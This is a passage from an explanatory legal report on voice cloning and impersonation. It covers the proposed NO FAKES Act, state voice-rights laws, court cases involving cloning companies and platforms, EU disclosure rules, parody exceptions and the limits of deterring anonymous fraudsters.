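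In the audio index, a folder of recordings labeled with the economist's name isn't a voiceprint. But if the operator also runs voice-matching software, her lawyers could quote Illston's test and argue that the operator could use the software to identify her at any time. Meta's case shows that this argument can reach a trial, but it doesn't yet show that the argument can succeed there.

The voiceprint database has the most serious legal problems. An operator in Illinois would need a signed release from every guest, and even then, charging for searches might break the rule against profiting from voiceprints. Protective services face the same difficulty, because BIPA has no exception for an index like Hive's or for a cloning company's list of blocked voices.

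No regulator in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to have ruled on an index of voices from podcasts. The Clearview decisions concerned faces in public material, while the HMRC decision concerned voices recorded in private calls.

Until one does, a cautious operator has good reason to take names from episode notes and avoid voiceprints. This would do little to prevent impersonation, since the stranger can still use a lawful transcript index to find the economist's voice.

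## Law on digital replicas and impersonation

Someone who imitates a prominent person's voice to steal money commits fraud, whether they use software or their own voice. Newer laws let the person imitated sue even if nobody lost money, and some also apply to the companies that made the voice clone or put it online. In the United States these are mostly state laws, because Congress has not created a general right over one's own voice.

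The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create one. Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced the current version on May 20, 2026, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Cruz alone blocked it on September 30. It does not appear to have passed either chamber since.

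Under the bill, a digital replica must be highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as a particular person. Every individual would have the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves, so the economist would not have to be famous to have that right.

No federal law appears to override state rules on voices. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them. The proposed NO FAKES Act would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except claims that state law already recognized on January 2, 2025, and claims about sexual or election-related replicas. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under Revised NO FAKES Act* suggests that the bill would add some certainty to the current patchwork of laws. Much of that patchwork would remain, however, because the older state laws would still be in force.

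### The impersonator

Under the bill, a person who knowingly published an unauthorised replica of the economist would owe her $5,000 for each work containing it, or her losses plus the impersonator's profits if that came to more. If one person had made 200 fake videos, roughly the number that fact-checkers found of John Mearsheimer, the minimum would be

200 × $5,000 = $1 million

An American version of the Fideuram fraud, however, would probably fall outside the NO FAKES Act because it would involve a private phone call. The bill covers the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica, and a call to one bank chairman is hardly public. This is despite a sponsor's statement, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, that AI should not give scammers "a free pass to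 exploit someone's voice". Prosecutors could still charge the caller with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, but the lawyer whose voice the caller had copied would then have no claim under the act.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, has a similar limit. It protects everyone's voice, including a simulation of it, and applies to anyone who makes that voice available to the public knowing that its owner did not agree. In many other states, the economist would have to rely on older law about celebrities. The leading case is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), in which the singer Bette Midler sued over a car advert that used a soundalike. The court protected a distinctive, widely known voice against deliberate imitation to sell a product. Few people would recognise the economist's voice, so she might not qualify.

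Two sets of federal rules deal with impersonation directly, but they mainly protect the person deceived. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. With a few exceptions, callers need the recipient's prior consent to use one. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. The law also applies to calls from abroad. It does not require the economist's consent, so a caller could use a clone of her voice without breaking the rule if the recipient had agreed to receive automated calls.

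Courts may also reject the ruling, because in 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's reading of this act. Voice messages on Signal or WhatsApp, the apps that the impersonators of American officials preferred, may not count as telephone calls.

The FCC acted less than three weeks after the fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call, and the FCC later fined him $6 million under rules on false caller ID. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. So a conviction is not certain even when the impersonator is known and lives in the United States.

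The other federal rule, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has banned posing as a government body or business, or as one of their officials or employees, since April 2024, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The voicemail in the voice of the Florida sheriff's officer fits this description well. A caller who claimed to be the economist speaking for her university would probably break the rule too, but this is less clear if the economist works for herself. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating any individual, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the change.

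### The company that made the clone

The NO FAKES Act would make a company liable for a cloning product in any of these situations:

- The company designed it mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission.
- It has little commercial use apart from that.
- The company promotes it for that purpose.

A general cloning service meets none of these conditions, and the bill expressly protects its owner from liability for replicas that customers publish. The four services that let Consumer Reports clone a voice after little more than ticking a box could therefore continue without stronger checks under the bill. Speechify's "Barack Obama voice simulator" would be at greater risk of liability because its name identifies the person it imitates. The ELVIS Act has a nearly identical limit, covering technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness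 without authorisation.

Courts have begun to apply older laws to companies that sell synthetic voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say they sold recordings on the freelancing site Fiverr to anonymous buyers who promised to use them only for research or internal tests. The actors allege that the buyers worked for the voice company Lovo, which then sold clones of both voices under invented names. Lehrman discovered his clone when he heard it on a podcast.

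In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them proceed with claims for breach of contract and under New York's publicity and consumer-protection laws. The ruling, apparently the most important in the case so far, helps people whose voices a company sells as a product, but the economist has no contract with the stranger to enforce.

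David Greene's suit against Google is closer to her situation because it concerns public broadcasts. Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (Boies Schiller Flexner, 2026), alleges that Google copied his voice for the default male host of NotebookLM, which turns users' documents into podcast-style conversations. According to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026), Google calls the suit "baseless" and says the voice belongs to a paid professional actor.

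Google moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law should displace Greene's state claims because they were really about copying recordings. In *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July. He reasoned that Greene's claims concern how NotebookLM sounds, and that copying recordings is only one way Google might have achieved that sound. Although a recording can contain a whole performance, it cannot contain a whole voice. Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer read that decision as covering imitation in general.

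The state judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, Coats (2026) reported in October in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. A demurrer is an objection that a claim fails even if every alleged fact is true, so the ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether Google copied anyone's voice.

The evidence of copying looks thin. According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, the suit cites a forensic analysis that found, with only 53–60% confidence, that Google trained the voice on Greene's recordings. Greene also argues that the host could not sound so much like him unless his speech had been in the training data. That does not follow, because the actor could simply sound like Greene, and a cloning system can imitate a voice it was never trained on. But Greene could win on the *Midler* theory without proving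 how Google did it, if he has evidence that Google set out to imitate him, such as instructions to the actor. His lawyers can now ask for such documents.

The NO FAKES Act would excuse a company for a purely coincidental voice match only if the person was not publicly recognised or the voice had no commercial value. Greene is publicly recognised and has a commercially valuable voice, so a company that learned of a similar accidental match might have to withdraw the voice or pay. The bill would not apply to anything Google did before it became law.

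The EU relies more on disclosure. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies that provide audio-generating systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and people who use such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Both duties started on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

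A clearly labelled clone of an economist's voice could satisfy the EU AI Act even if she objected to it, though other European laws might still help her. Under the NO FAKES Act, a label would not be a defence. Neither law can ensure that fraudsters label their clones.

### The platform that hosts it

Section 230, a 1996 law, often shields American platforms from liability for what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state laws on voices and likenesses. The NO FAKES Act would classify its new right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not protect platforms from claims under the act.

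The platform would instead get conditional protection. Once it received a valid notice, it would have to remove the replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the file's digital fingerprint, an identifier unique to that material.

| Who breaks the rules | Minimum damages under the NO FAKES Act |
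|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

At $5,000 per display, a careless platform would reach the maximum after 150 displays, which a popular video might get in a minute.

The fingerprint rule would do less for people like Yanis Varoufakis, who has found hundreds of different fake videos of himself. A fingerprint can catch a second upload of the same file, but not a new script read in the same cloned voice. He would have to find and report each new fake, because the bill does not require platforms to look for replicas. A platform could choose to search for his voice with a service like Hive's.

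Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright act. It would let anyone object when a realistic digital imitation of their voice or appearance is published without their consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. Platforms told about an illegal imitation would have to deal with it under the EU's existing rules on illegal content. The government wanted the amendment to take effect on March 31, 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law by then. Lithuania has had its own proposal on AI imitations since 2026.

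The Danish right would be part of copyright law, even though a voice is not a creative work. American lawyers would find that odd, since Breyer's order let Greene's case stay in state court only because copyright doesn't cover voices.

### The archive that supplied the audio

An archive that publishes genuine recordings does not publish digital replicas, so the NO FAKES Act would not make it liable when someone else clones a voice from those recordings. The ELVIS Act would not normally apply either, because the archive finds and plays real speech rather than producing fakes. Its legal risk comes mostly from privacy law, as in the Illinois voiceprint suits.

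The bill could matter to an archive that collected fakes by mistake, such as the cloned episodes in Sanderson Jones's podcast feed. A commercial archive would generally be liable only if it knew that the episodes were unauthorised replicas, or avoided finding out. It should be safe if it removed them promptly after learning they were fake. Nonprofit libraries and archives would have a separate exemption if they had trained staff, a public mission and lawfully acquired collections open to the public or outside researchers. A company selling searches to investors would not qualify. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* that the exemption is meant to avoid obstructing research on digital replicas.

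A Chinese case shows that a company that supplies recordings could be liable for an AI voice made from them. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose audiobook recordings had been used to make a synthetic voice for sale. A media company owned the copyright in the recordings and had given them to a software company for AI processing. The court held that owning the recordings did not include the right to license an AI version of her voice, and ordered the two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. Other companies further down the supply chain owed no damages because they were not at fault.

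The media company had deliberately supplied one woman's speech for AI use. An archive that lets the public play the economist's interviews has done nothing comparable, but an archive that sold a package of the economist's speech to a cloning company would come much closer to what the media company did. Under Chinese law, at least, permission from the podcasts that own the recordings might not be enough.

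The NO FAKES Act would apply a similar principle to contracts. A licence to create a digital replica of a living adult would have to be signed, include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. A podcast release covering "any technology now known or later invented" would probably not be specific enough. However, the bill would not apply to contracts signed before it became law, so it would not affect a broad release that the economist signed years ago.

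### Parody, reporting and criticism

The main objection to laws like these is that they could suppress lawful speech, especially about powerful people. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody campaign advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then challenged California's new laws restricting election deepfakes. A federal judge struck down one of the laws in 2025 for violating the First Amendment. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators had similar concerns about the NO FAKES Act in committee, but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

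The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Suppose that someone publishes three clips containing a clone of a finance minister's voice:

- In a comedy sketch, the minister sings about a tax rise. The parody exception should cover this.
- A news programme plays part of a scam call in the minister's voice to warn viewers. The news exception should apply, because the clone is the subject of the report.
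- A campaigner has the clone read out the minister's real but little-noticed written promise not to raise the tax. This may count as criticism, but it also gives the false impression that the minister said the words aloud.

The third clip is the hardest to judge because the bill protects criticism only if the replica's use is "consistent with the public interest", and people will disagree about what that means. The campaigner could avoid the problem by reading the promise in their own voice, or might find a real recording of the minister saying something similar in a speaker-labelled archive.

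Satire doesn't excuse every use of a voice. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for two videos narrated by an AI imitation of a well-known German dubbing actor. The videos mocked politicians rather than the actor, and the YouTuber was also promoting an online shop.

A platform may take down a clip even if an exception would protect it in court. If the minister's office sends a notice, the platform risks damages by leaving the clip up but risks nothing under the bill by taking it down. The 2026 version tries to correct this with a counter-notice, which CMS, an international law firm, considers the most significant change. To send one, the campaigner would have to explain why the clip was lawful, give an address and telephone number, and sign in person before a notary. The platform could then restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless the minister sued.

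If parliament votes on the tax next Tuesday, the two weeks would end after the vote. An anonymous critic would also have to reveal their identity to the minister. The sender of a knowingly false notice would owe at least $25,000, and a false notice would count as knowing if the sender hadn't considered the exceptions in good faith. The penalty might discourage the worst abuse, but it wouldn't help much with borderline clips like the third one.

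### Fraudsters whom nobody can find

Damages and fines deter people who expect to pay them. A rough condition for a penalty to deter a fraudster who cares only about money is

penalty × chance of having to pay it > expected gain

Suppose that a fraud brings in $100,000 and the fraudster has a 1% chance of being identified and made to pay. The penalty would have to exceed

$100,000 / 0.01 = $10 million

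whereas the NO FAKES Act's minimum for one fake work would add an expected cost of $50. Prison is a stronger threat, but the fraudster already faces it under ordinary fraud law. If the fraudster is abroad, investigators also need another country's help to make an arrest or recover the money.

The bill would help victims identify some anonymous publishers. The economist could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering a platform to disclose what it knew about the person who posted a fake video. If her paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge weighing the evidence. Someone who opened the account with a false name and a disposable email address might still remain anonymous, while a satirist who carelessly used a real name would be easier to find.

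Duties on cloning services could do more because they can stop a fraud before the victim sends money. A law could require cloning companies to check consent and identity and to record which account made each clip. In the example above, even if these records raised the chance of collecting the penalty from 1% to 5%, the penalty would still need to be $2 million, so refusing to make the clone would matter more than punishing the customer later.

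Such checks slow down honest customers, and the records would attract thieves. The checks also can't stop someone who downloads a cloning model and runs it at home. That person still needs a phone network or messaging app to reach the victim and a bank to receive the money, so lawmakers could also place duties on those companies, such as requiring banks to delay a large transfer to a new account until someone confirms it through a separate channel.
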